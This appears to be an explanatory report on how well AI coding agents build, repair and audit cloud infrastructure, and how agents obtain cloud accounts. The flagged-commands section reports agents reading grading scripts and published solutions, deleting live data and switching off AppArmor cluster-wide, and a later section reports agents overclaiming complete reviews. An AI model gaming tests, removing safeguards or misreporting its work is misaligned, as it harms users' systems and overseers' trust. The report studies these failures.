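| Cursor CLI, Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 27 | 10 | $15.47 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.1% | 23 | 8 | $193.93 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.6% | 17 | 8 | about $1.00 |
| OpenCode, MiMo V2.5 | 53.0% | 14 | 6 | $0.82 |

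Scores depend heavily on the model, even when the agent program stays the same. Claude Code scored 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 and 89.2% with Fable 5. A higher cost per attempt does not reliably mean a higher score. Fable 5 cost about $1.60 per attempt, while Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more than $5 and did worse, mainly because it kept going when it was stuck. In one attempt it took 1,630 steps and read about 60 million tokens. Gao and colleagues keep a live leaderboard, and models released since then may well have beaten these scores.

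The researchers sorted many of the checks by what they test. Agents passed functional checks, which test whether the repair worked, 91.5% of the time. They passed durability checks, which test whether the repair survives a restart, 80.9% of the time. An agent fails a durability check if, for example, it changes a network setting on the running machine but doesn't save it to the configuration file. Agents passed cleanup checks, which look for leftovers, only 38.9% of the time.

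The cleanup figure comes from two tasks, so it is not a general rate. The first recreates a real incident at a university computing center. A rebuilt server had a new identity that didn't match the central registry of Pelican, a system for sharing research data, so clients couldn't connect. The agent has to restore trust between the server and the registry, get the dependent services working and close the incident record. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks but left the incident record open. Only one of 54 attempts closed it. The second task involves Slurm, which schedules jobs on a cluster. Agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks on this task, often leaving behind installation debris or outdated limits.

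The instructions may partly explain why 53 of 54 attempts failed the same check. Gao and colleagues deliberately included constraints that operators take for granted and that test instructions seldom spell out. A new employee might also fix the servers without knowing about the incident record. But an agent that runs the club's hosting alone will often meet unwritten expectations like this, so the failure is still informative.

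Some agents caused damage while diagnosing a problem. In one task, the agent must recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database the ordinary way can trigger a merge that discards the pages the agent needs. Of the 18 pairs, 13 made this mistake in at least one attempt. The agents should have copied the files before opening the database, although inspecting a system first is normally good practice.

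### The 27 flagged commands

After the runs, a language model reviewed the agents' commands for seven kinds of dangerous action. It flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands (0.16%), in 16 of the 515 attempts that have logs (about 3%). The percentage of attempts is more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, since one command can be enough to lose data.

Most of the flags do not involve damage. In 22 cases the agent was probing the test itself, usually by listing the folders that hold the grading scripts. Two commands ran the grading script and read the score files, and two others downloaded the published solution. Nineteen of the 22 were on the log-recovery task. The researchers disclosed the behavior but kept the affected results, so some scores may be too high. Grok 4.5 had three of these flags. Fable 5 had no flags of any kind, and its logs are complete.

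The other five flags were for actions that would worry an administrator. Three were for destructive shortcuts, including deleting the live copies of a database's data and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group. The other two were for switching off AppArmor, a Linux security feature, across a seven-machine Ceph cluster to get around a single rule that other attempts dealt with individually.

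Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was one of the two pairs that switched off AppArmor. It was also the only pair to complete the Ceph task perfectly all three times, so its attempt with the flagged command got full marks. The checks tested whether the storage system worked.

Five flags don't give a reliable rate. The reviewing model can miss things, and some pairs have very few logs, in the worst case for only one of 36 attempts. But the flags show that an agent with root access will sometimes remove a safeguard to finish a job, even when nobody has tried to mislead it.

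### What 77.8% means for a longer job

Fable 5 finished 28 of 36 attempts perfectly, or 77.8%. Putting the tennis club's site online and keeping it there takes several tasks of this size. If there were five, each with that chance of success and independent of the others, all five would succeed with a probability of

0.778⁵ ≈ 0.28,

or about 28%. To have a 90% chance of getting through all five, the agent would need to succeed about 98% of the time on each.

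Failures evidently cluster on particular tasks, which limits how much retrying helps. The best pair solved 10 of 12 tasks, or 83%, within three tries. If failures were random, the chance of failing the same task three times would be 0.222³, or about 1%, so three tries would solve about 99% of tasks. The chance of two or more of the 12 tasks remaining unsolved would be less than 1%.

Six of the pair's eight imperfect attempts were on Pelican and Slurm, the two tasks with cleanup checks, and it never got either completely right. The other two were on Ceph tasks. On the ten tasks other than Pelican and Slurm, it succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, or 93%. At that rate, it would succeed at five tasks in a row about 71% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because it excludes the two worst tasks after the fact. Still, it suggests that 28% is a poor forecast for any particular job. An agent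 doing only work it handles well would finish far more often than that, while one whose job includes a step like Pelican would almost never finish completely.

The CDK study has the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried each task five times and passed 28.8% of the attempts. If every attempt had an independent 28.8% chance of passing, the model would have solved about 82% of the tasks at least once, but it solved 41%.

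Outside a test, retries also require somebody to know that the first try failed. The best-of-three figures rely on hidden checks to pick the best attempt. The tennis club would see a working site and have no reason to ask for another attempt. If the agent has a blind spot, it is likely to make the same mistake on a second try, so a different model or a person with a checklist would be a better reviewer.

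### Repairing live incidents

A site also has to stay up after the agent builds it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 incidents in applications that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across a group of machines. The researchers introduce a fault, such as a wrong port number, while real applications are running with simulated users. The agent can read logs and measurements and run any Kubernetes command. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist, and then a repair, which SREGym's software tests on the live system. The grading model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

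| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both | Both, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus is an agent built for this kind of work. Noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault, lowered the rate of correct diagnosis for every pair. All the agents tended to take the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause. In several cases an agent saw evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the harmless disturbance it was already investigating.

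Agents often fixed systems they had misunderstood. When Claude Code's diagnosis was wrong, its repair still worked 54% of the time without noise. Sometimes it recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Restarting part of the application made up between 29% and 40% of the changes by Claude Code and Codex. A repair without a correct diagnosis may be good enough for someone who mainly wants a site back online, but the same failure can return if nobody knows the cause.

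The agents did much worse on 13 incidents of kinds that earlier tests lacked. In one, a disk returns occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk. In another, the application gives up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief spike in processor load makes every request time out, and the retries overload the system, which stays overloaded after the spike has passed. No agent identified both parts of the cause, the retry settings and the shortage of capacity.

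A customer of a managed database would seldom have to diagnose a failing disk, since that is the provider's job, but a retry storm can happen on any cloud. The scores for this group are also unstable. Claude Code got both parts right in 28.2% of these runs without noise and in 48.7% with it. Noise is unlikely to have improved the scores, so the difference probably reflects the small sample of 39 runs in each condition.

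These results are for models from spring 2026. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), released the same month, the leading models of the time similarly scored below 50% on diagnosing Kubernetes incidents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the best pair in SREGym, came sixteenth of 18 in InfraBench, so the strongest agents available now would probably do considerably better on these incidents too.

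### Whether longer tasks are the problem

One possible explanation for the remaining failures is that infrastructure jobs are too long for current models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

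The InfraBench tasks look shorter than that. Agents usually get 30 minutes per task, which isn't the same as 30 minutes of human time, but most of the tasks would probably take an experienced administrator a few hours at most. If we assume for simplicity that the risk of failure builds up evenly over a task, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete about 90% of four-hour tasks (0.5^(4/27)). That is close to the best pair's average, but task length doesn't explain why the pair almost always succeeded on ten tasks and never fully succeeded on two. One of the ten, the repair of a damaged storage array, has 15 checks, the same number as Pelican, and Fable 5 passed all of them in every attempt.

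*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time is fairly robust to different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, which is still long compared with these repairs.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the same applied to infrastructure, a model with a nominal horizon of about a day could start to struggle with tasks shorter than an hour, and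 task length would matter after all.

But Naam's comparison also suggests that the difference might be whether a program can check the answer, which is possible for METR's tasks but not for much real work. The infrastructure test results fit this. Agents did well when an error from AWS, a failed connection or a site that didn't load showed that something was still wrong. They did badly on overly broad permissions, settings that wouldn't survive a restart and incident records left open, none of which produces an error. Surveying a large account is hard for the same reason, since no error appears when the agent misses a server.

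If this is right, the tennis club would gain more from writing down its unstated requirements as checks than from splitting the job into shorter pieces. The agent could restart the server and make another test booking, or compare the list of resources in the account with the list the site needs. Zhang and colleagues found that detailed error messages led to far more repaired templates than a bare notice of failure did, so specific checks should help here too. InfraBench hides its checks from the agents, so its results can't show how much such checks would help.

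## How well agents answer questions about a large cloud account

Questions about an existing account get harder to answer as the account grows. The tennis club could find out which roles can read its storage by looking at one bucket (AWS's name for a storage container) and two or three roles. A large company may have thousands of buckets and tens of thousands of roles, and an answer that leaves out half of them looks the same as a complete one.

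### Why "which roles can read my storage?" is hard

No single basic API call returns the answer to a question about all the buckets in an account. Cloud providers keep no central view of an account's state, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, so a program has to list the buckets and then query each one.

Access rules also overlap. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, either the role's policy or the bucket's policy can give a role access to a bucket in the same account. A permissions boundary, which limits what one identity can do, or an organization-wide policy may remove some of that access, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. An agent that reads only the bucket policies misses every role whose access comes from the role's own policy. Some of these roles are easy to overlook because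 a policy that allows every action lets a role read every bucket without listing storage permissions.

An agent also has limited turns and time. If it inspects buckets one at a time, it will run out of both long before it finishes the list.

### 28 questions about a live AWS estate

In September 2026, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues tested agents on questions of this kind in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* All six authors work for Sola Security, which sells the system that performed best. They gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) the AWS command line and read-only credentials for a real company's AWS accounts. The agents got the text of each question but no inventory or hints about where to look.

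The third system, the Sola Security Brain, builds a database of the company's resources and their relationships in advance, then answers questions from it. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than either agent used. A separate agent surveyed the accounts and proposed questions, and a security practitioner removed the unrealistic ones. The remaining 28 included "Who can decrypt my KMS keys?" and "What should I fix first?"

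| | Sola Security Brain | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage, all 28 questions | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Coverage, 4 questions on how far a break-in could spread | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Coverage, 4 questions on secrets and keys | 0.528 | 0.425 | 0.290 |
| Questions led outright | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Average time per question | 194 seconds | 172 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Metered model cost per question | not measured | $0.58 | $1.09 |

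Sola's product and Codex tied on the remaining question. Codex cost so much because it sends the accumulated output back to the model on every turn, using about 314,000 input tokens per question.

Goldberg and colleagues also calculate that their product costs 17.8 times less per question than Claude Code. But a factor of five comes from using a cheaper model, and the calculation leaves out the cost of building the database.

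### What the coverage score measures

Nobody had a list of the correct answers, so the researchers used pooled relative recall, a method from research on search engines. A language model split each answer into separate claims about the accounts. It then merged the three systems' claims into one pool, without knowing which system had made which claim. A system's coverage is the fraction of the pooled claims that it made.

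Suppose three systems have to list the roles that can read a company's storage, and 20 roles can. Together, the systems list eight different roles, all correct.

| System | Roles it names | Share of the pool (8) | Share of the truth (20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 75% | 30% |
| B | 1, 2, 7 | 37.5% | 15% |
| C | 2, 8 | 25% | 10% |

The 12 roles that nobody found don't lower any system's score. If a fourth system found those 12, A's share of the pool would drop from 75% to 30%, although its answer hadn't changed. The comparison between systems is more reliable, since A finds twice as much as B by either measure. Similarly, the Sola result supports the claim that the product found about 1.6 times as much as Claude Code, but it doesn't show that Claude Code found 34% of what was there.

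For the real score, the judging model rated each claim on four levels of security importance, so a dangerous grant counts more than a trivial one. It also reduced the credit for claims poorly grounded in the resources they named. The systems ranked in the same order in all three rounds of grading, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each score. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could still have made the same mistakes about what matters in every round.

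The three scores add up to 1.17, compared with 3 if every system had found everything in the pool and received full credit. Lost credit explains some of the shortfall, and "riskiest" has no single right answer, but the systems apparently found rather different things. When independent searches overlap this little, there is usually a good deal that none of them found.

### Forty buckets out of 5,000

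When asked which roles could read the company's buckets, Claude Code replied that no bucket policies existed and concluded that there were no public or cross-account grants. It had checked four families of buckets and, according to a note below the answer, had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets.

According to Sola's database, 65 buckets had a wildcard grant, a rule that offers read access to anyone. Five outside accounts also had read access, one of them to 53 buckets. Some of the wildcard grants may have been harmless, because other settings can block public access, but a security team would have to know about each grant to check it.

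Even a random sample of 40 would have been too small. With 65 such buckets among 5,000, the chance of seeing none of them is

(1 − 65/5,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The agent would have needed to check about 230 buckets for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and all 5,000 to be sure of listing every one.

Goldberg and colleagues call this pattern "sample-and-generalise" and report it in both agents, but they didn't measure how often it happens. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same error, which it calls over-closure, and defines when "I found none" justifies "there are none". The evidence must be complete and must cover everything the question asks about. A full list of the buckets in one account is complete, but it can't settle a question about a company with ten accounts.

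In tests on short texts, three small models given a plain prompt wrongly answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 12% and 28%. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt made one of them fail to say "no" in 31% of the cases where the evidence was complete, up from 13% with the rule alone. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors, so the definition matters more here than the size of the effect.

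The evidence is better on how current agents report incomplete work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them in their own companies' agent programs, on five large review jobs, including a security review of 100 Terraform files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent never saw any distinctive line from at least one file it was supposed to review. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The Terraform files would have filled about 11% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so lack of room was not why agents missed files.

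Splitting the job among subagents, helper agents that each take a part, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 in 600 runs with subagents forbidden to 195 in 600 runs with subagents required. Of these, the number that were misleading fell from about 276 to 183, but their share rose from 81% to 94%.

The researchers designed these jobs to be demanding and used files on a disk rather than a cloud account, so the rates don't transfer directly. The bucket answer would probably have passed as honest in this test, because the agent disclosed that it had used a sample. Its mistake was putting that disclosure in a note below a sentence that made a claim about every bucket.

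Models also tend to conclude too early in customer support. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, March 2026), a study by researchers at Fudan University and Alibaba, turned real cloud support tickets into 1,500 tasks without tools and 425 with them. The tools replay recorded outputs, so the models don't create or change anything in a cloud, and the scores measure how well they advise customers. The best model tested, GPT-5, resolved 16.7% of the tasks with tools and 23.8% of those without on the first try. The models did worst when the right reply was a question, because they proposed a solution before they had the facts. The study tested older models on a different job, so it adds little to the estimate of what an agent can do through a cloud API.

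### What a script that lists everything would change

Claude Code and Codex can both write scripts, and a short one could have prevented the bucket error. It would list the 5,000 buckets, request each one's policy and print only the buckets that grant access to outsiders. This takes about 5,000 API calls but only one or two of the agent's turns, because the model reads only the script's output. If each call takes half a second and the script makes 20 at a time, it finishes in about two minutes. The script must also count the buckets it isn't allowed to inspect, so that they aren't counted as having no policy.

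Goldberg and colleagues say the budget is what limited the agents. They capped Claude Code's turns and limited each Codex run to 900 seconds. But Codex's 28 runs took 4,256 seconds in total, so at most four of them can have reached the time limit. In most runs, Codex apparently stopped because it judged its answer good enough. The questions' wording may have encouraged this, since the researchers deliberately avoided signaling that they wanted a complete list. A user who asks for every bucket and a count of how many the agent checked might get a much better answer, though nobody has tested this on the same accounts.

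Working out who can read what requires combining the policies' overlapping rules for every role, not just listing the policies. Software other than a language model can do this. AWS (2025) extended its IAM Access Analyzer to identify which users and roles in an organization can access selected storage and databases. The analyzer evaluates all the relevant policies with automated reasoning and repeats the check daily. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, these findings and those on outside access together cover all possible access to a resource. Other tools, such as Steampipe and CloudQuery, present a cloud's configuration as database tables that an agent could query.

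An earlier Sola study, *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), suggests that prepared data of this kind matters a great deal. The study kept the questions the same and varied how much structured information Sola's own agent received, with each of three models. With more structured information, the agent's answers were about 34% more correct in relative terms, and it needed about 70% fewer exploratory queries. Claude Code's three wins in the later study are consistent with this, since they came on questions such as "Which secrets can more than one identity read?", where Sola's database had no ready-made relationship to look up.

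The September study is therefore good evidence that an agent with a prepared inventory beats one that explores a large account from scratch for a few minutes, but weak evidence that a customer needs Sola's inventory in particular. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that a coding agent with security instructions and MCP servers would be a stronger competitor, and that a fixed set of correct answers would be a better standard than the pool.

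Since July, Sola has had a framework that could test agents against known correct answers. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes frozen copies of invented organizations. An agent can query a copy as database tables or use the ordinary AWS command line to query it through an imitation of the providers' own APIs. A coding agent's score would be the share of the correct answers it found.

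### Bringing infrastructure code up to date from the log

An inventory goes out of date as soon as the account changes. Infrastructure as code has this problem too, because people also make changes in the dashboard or on the command line, often during an outage. The files then no longer match the account, which is called drift. If someone at the tennis club opens a port by hand, the next Terraform run may close it, because Terraform changes the account to match its files. Terraform also doesn't detect a server that someone created by hand.

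Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and AWS, built a system called NSync to update the files. It relies on the fact that every change, whichever interface it came from, ends in an API call that the provider can log. NSync reads this log instead of scanning the whole account:

1. It discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts. In the largest test project, a log held about 3,700 events on average, of which about eight had changed anything.
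2. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource. The names can mislead. `CreateTags`, for example, updates a resource that already exists.
3. Fixed rules reduce the labels to their net effect, so that attaching a disk and then detaching it cancels out.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files, using a read-only report of the differences that remain, and reviews its own edits. It can't test them by deploying, because that would change the live account.
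5. The agent saves what it learned about the project for next time.

The researchers created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, with 47 to 1,930 resources each, and ran them on real AWS infrastructure. A repair counted as correct if Terraform then planned no changes other than importing resources created outside Terraform. For comparison, they gave a general agent the same model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), the same log of changes, and ordinary file and shell tools.

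| | NSync | General agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on a single attempt | 80% | 49% |
| Correct within three attempts | 97% | 71% |
| Average tokens per case | 0.47 million | 0.69 million |

Most of the advantage seems to come from the report in step 4. On one project, removing it cut the three-attempt score from 98% to 60%. Removing the log analysis in steps 2 and 3 left the score at 98% but increased token use by about 30%. The general agent had relied on Terraform's preview, which lists steps to undo any change made elsewhere, and the agent sometimes concluded that it should reapply the old files. Current models would probably make this mistake less often, so the gap may be smaller today.

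NSync needs Terraform files that were accurate when the log began, so it couldn't have produced the first inventory of the 5,000 buckets. It also keeps every change, including mistakes. If someone opened the club's database to the whole internet while debugging and forgot to close it, NSync would copy the rule allowing that access into the files.

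## How an agent gets an account, a way to pay and a first token

The agents in all of these tests started with working credentials, which a user with no cloud account doesn't yet have. According to Cloudflare, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token from a provider before it can put anything online. A person usually gets all three. In 2026, Cloudflare and AWS introduced methods for agents to request them. These methods differ mainly in what the person still has to do and when.

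### What the older sign-up establishes

AWS now calls the older sign-up, described at the start, "advanced". Each of its steps gives AWS something different.

| What the person does | What the provider gains | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enters an emailed code | An inbox that the applicant can read, for bills and warnings | The applicant's real name |
| Enters a code from a phone | A second way to reach the applicant, and one that costs more to obtain than an email address | Who owns the phone |
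| Gives a card | Someone to charge, whom a bank already has as a customer | Whether the cardholder expects these charges |
| Accepts the agreement | A contract that makes the customer responsible for the account | Whether the customer read it |
| Signs in with a second factor | Evidence that the person at the screen has the owner's device as well as the password | What the person will do next |
| Creates a token in the dashboard | A deliberate decision to let a program in, with a list of what it may do | Which program will use the token |

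Together, these steps make it expensive to open accounts in bulk, though none of them proves identity the way a passport check does. They also make a person stop and notice that they are taking on a cloud account, which nobody designed them to do.

Providers check customers mainly to prevent fraud and unpaid bills, but the US government has also sought to require identity checks. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to make providers of cloud infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, which was still only a proposal at the start of 2025. It would require providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and to have a procedure for verifying the customer's identity, even for free trials. Such a rule would also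 affect domestic customers, since a provider would have to ask everyone for some information to tell which customers are foreign. It would be hard to reconcile with any route that lets an agent deploy before anyone has given a name.

### The browser sign-in behind `aws login`

For years, the awkward part on AWS was the token. A developer who wanted to run commands would typically create an access key in the dashboard and paste it into a file. AWS (2025) announced an alternative in November of that year, the command `aws login`, which turns an ordinary browser sign-in into temporary credentials. It works like this:

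1. The person or the agent types `aws login`. The command-line tool makes up a random secret and opens the browser at AWS's sign-in page. It sends along a hash of the secret, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original.
2. The person signs in, with a second factor if the account requires one. Someone who already has a session open in the browser only has to choose to continue with it.
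3. AWS sends a one-time code back to the tool, at an address on the same machine.
4. The tool returns the code to AWS together with the original secret. AWS checks the secret against the hash and issues the credentials.

The exchange in steps 1 and 4 is an OAuth extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Another program that intercepted the code in step 3 could not use it, because that program would not have the secret.

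The agent can do everything here except step 2, which may take a person one click. The credentials carry the rights of whichever identity the person chooses in the browser, so signing in as the root user gives the agent root credentials. AWS also provides `aws login --remote` for servers without a browser, but it delivers the credentials from a device that has one, so a person is still needed. Administrators of an organization can block `aws login` on its member accounts by denying two permissions that it depends on.

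A session can last at most 12 hours, so an agent that starts work at 6 p.m. on Friday would lose access by 6 a.m. on Saturday, 51 hours before its user returns to the office at 9 a.m. on Monday.

Users of AWS's newer projects can connect an agent with less effort. According to AWS, the owner opens the project's settings, chooses an option for AI coding tools, copies a ready-made prompt and pastes it into the agent. The prompt directs the agent to a script that sets up the connection, so the owner copies instructions for obtaining a secret instead of the secret itself. An agent that only needs to read about AWS can skip this setup, because AWS's plugins for Claude Code, Codex and Devin (another coding agent) can search the documentation without credentials.

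### Opening a Cloudflare account through Stripe

`aws login` requires an existing account. On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe opened a route that starts before the user has a Cloudflare account. The user installs Stripe's command-line tool with a plugin named Stripe Projects, signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The user can then tell the agent to build something and put it on a new domain.

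The process starts with discovery, in which the agent runs `stripe projects catalog` to list the services offered by Cloudflare and other providers, then picks what the job needs. Cloudflare calls the list "arguably overwhelming to humans" but says it gives agents exactly the context they need. The user doesn't have to know which companies are on the list. This is convenient, but the agent may end up choosing which company the user has a contract with.

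The next step is authorization. Suppose the agent asks for a domain name by running `stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain`. Stripe tells Cloudflare who the signed-in user is. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and sends credentials back to Stripe's tool, which stores them for the agent to use. If the address already has an account, Cloudflare shows the user an OAuth page, where the user decides whether to give the agent access. An existing customer may therefore have to do more than a new one, which makes sense because the existing account may contain things worth protecting.

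Cloudflare receives the result of Stripe's identity checks and doesn't repeat them. How much those checks establish varies by account. A business that takes payments through Stripe has had to tell Stripe who runs it, but someone who just opened an account to try the tool may have proved little more than that they control an email address.

Stripe includes a payment token in the request so that Cloudflare can bill the user. Neither the request nor the agent's transcript has to contain a card number. If the user has no card on file with Stripe, the agent asks for one. Once a card is on file, the agent can start subscriptions, buy domains and incur usage charges.

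The person therefore has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms (which Cloudflare says a human must do), and add a card if there isn't one. The customer is the user, whose name is on the account and whose card pays for it, though Cloudflare loosely summarized the launch elsewhere on its blog by saying that agents can "now be Cloudflare customers".

Stripe limits what the agent can spend to $100 a month at any one provider by default. The limit applies to each provider separately, so the total grows with the number of providers. If an agent uses five of them, say for hosting, a database, email, logins and monitoring, the most it can spend under the default is

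5 × $100 = $500 a month,

or $6,000 over a year in which it reaches every limit every month. Cloudflare describes no overall limit across providers, so a sixth would add another $100. If the limits reset on the first of the month, an agent in a loop could also spend $500 on the last day of one month and $500 the next morning.

A $500 bill would hurt a tennis club but not ruin it. Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that buys dozens of domains. At roughly $10 for a common kind of domain, the cap would stop it after about ten. The protection is weaker once the user raises the cap, because Cloudflare then suggests budget alerts, which only send a message.

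Any platform whose users are already signed in can take Stripe's role, which Cloudflare calls the "orchestrator". For example, a company that makes a coding agent could get an account and a token for its user with one API call to Cloudflare. Cloudflare can also act as the orchestrator, letting its customers create databases at PlanetScale and pay for them through their Cloudflare billing. At launch, Stripe Projects was in open beta, and Stripe and Cloudflare had not yet published a full specification.

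### An account that lasts 60 minutes

With Cloudflare's temporary accounts, the agent needs nothing from the user at first, not even a signed-in session somewhere else. It works through Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool:

1. The agent tries to deploy. Nobody has signed in, so Wrangler can't go ahead, and it prints a message telling the agent about an option named `--temporary`.
2. The agent runs `wrangler deploy --temporary`. Cloudflare creates an account, gives Wrangler a token for it and puts the site online.
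3. Wrangler prints a claim link, which the agent passes on to the user.
4. The user opens the link, signs up for Cloudflare or signs in, and takes over the account with everything in it, including any databases.

If nobody claims the account within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes it. Until then, the agent can change and redeploy the site any number of times. In the demonstration by Chatterjee and colleagues, the user asks for a very simple page and tells the agent not to ask questions. The agent learns of the option from Wrangler's message, deploys the page, fetches its public address with `curl` and confirms that the text is right. It then changes the text, redeploys to the same account and checks the page again.

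Step 1 is cleverly designed because it puts the instruction in the error output, at the point where the agent would otherwise fail. Agents read error output closely, so they can find out about the new option even if they learned Wrangler's commands before it existed and the user doesn't mention it.

If the club's treasurer leaves an agent to work overnight and it deploys a trial version of the booking page at two in the morning, the page will be gone by three unless someone claims the account. The agent can deploy it again in the morning, but the page can't stay up without a person. Temporary accounts are therefore useful for testing work at a real public address, which a local emulator can't offer. For a site meant to last, they only postpone the sign-up by up to an hour. Until someone claims the account, the claim link is also the only thing that connects it to the user, so the agent shouldn't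 leave that link in a public log.

In May 2026 Cloudflare also helped WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software to other companies, launch a more general proposal called auth.md. Chatterjee and colleagues describe it as something anyone can adopt to let agents open new accounts using existing OAuth standards. It is meant to let an agent sign up with a service that has no partnership with Stripe or anyone else. The Stripe protocol adds payment to OAuth, but auth.md as they describe it covers only the account, so an agent that used it to join a paid service would presumably still need someone to pay.

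### What Claude Code did when it "created" an AWS account

In "I Let Claude Code Create My AWS Account," published on November 24, 2026, AWS developer advocate Rohini Gaonkar reported that Claude Code had started the newer sign-up. Ganglani's retelling counts five steps and one approval. In it, the agent calls a sign-up tool on AWS's MCP server, AWS creates a project containing an account, and the command-line tool gives the agent temporary credentials, after which the agent starts deploying.

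AWS's documentation of the same sign-up gives the person rather more to do.

| | Gaonkar's walkthrough, as Ganglani retells it | AWS's documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing in | The agent starts the sign-up from one prompt | The person logs in through Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon, enters an emailed code and sets a password |
| Contact details | Not among the five steps | The person gives a name and contact details |
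| Credits | $100 at sign-up, and up to $100 more to earn | Some applicants don't qualify for the Free Tier and go straight to the Paid Plan |
| Card | Not needed until the user upgrades | AWS may ask for one and hold $1 on it for three to five days |
| Availability | AWS "now lets" agents do this | A limited number of customers |

The two descriptions are mostly compatible. AWS describes the procedure for someone who starts at its website, and the agent's version may be shorter. If the browser already has a Google session open, AWS uses it, so the login may take only a moment. Ganglani's statement that no human touches a root user or pastes a key is probably true, but it is much narrower than a claim that no human takes part. Most likely, the agent opened the right page and collected the credentials at the end, while Gaonkar dealt with a few screens in between. Gaonkar works for AWS, so the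 sign-up may have gone more smoothly than a stranger's would.

The most important difference is whether a card is required. Ganglani's article suggests that a user can get a working account without one. Under AWS's rules, only some applicants need a card, and an agent can't tell in advance whether its user will be one of them. AWS says the $1 hold is there to verify the account and prevent fraud.

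Where AWS grants the credits, they take the place of a payment method and last until they are spent or the account is six months old. An agent that mistakenly left something running at $5 a day would use up the first $100 in 20 days. Once the credits end, the user has to upgrade to the Paid Plan to continue. Ganglani points out that the upgrade is irreversible and covers every project under the account. Other providers offer new customers similar credits for shorter periods. *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists $300 over 90 days for Google Cloud and $200 over 30 days for Azure.

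The simpler sign-up produces a more restricted account. According to AWS's comparison, the customer can't choose a region, use savings plans or declare the account compliant with US health-data rules. AWS manages the organization-wide policies and decides the default permissions inside each project. IAM Access Analyzer, which could have shown who can read the storage, isn't available either. A customer who needs any of this can activate the advanced features later. The missing features hardly matter for the tennis club, and a volunteer without AWS experience would probably do better with the new sign-up than the old one.

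The new accounts also lack AWS Marketplace, the company's shop for other firms' software, although it is opening up to agents. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies can give an agent a budget and rules for choosing what to buy. The company makes its decision once, before the agent has found anything to buy. Eleven days later, Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, reported that US customers can buy some of the software without an AWS account, using an email address or social login and a card. Julia Chen of AWS told Haranas that the people who sign off on purchases, such as finance controllers and legal reviewers, usually don't have an AWS account.

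### The steps side by side

This table compares what a person had to do at the start in the older AWS sign-up and in the newer routes.

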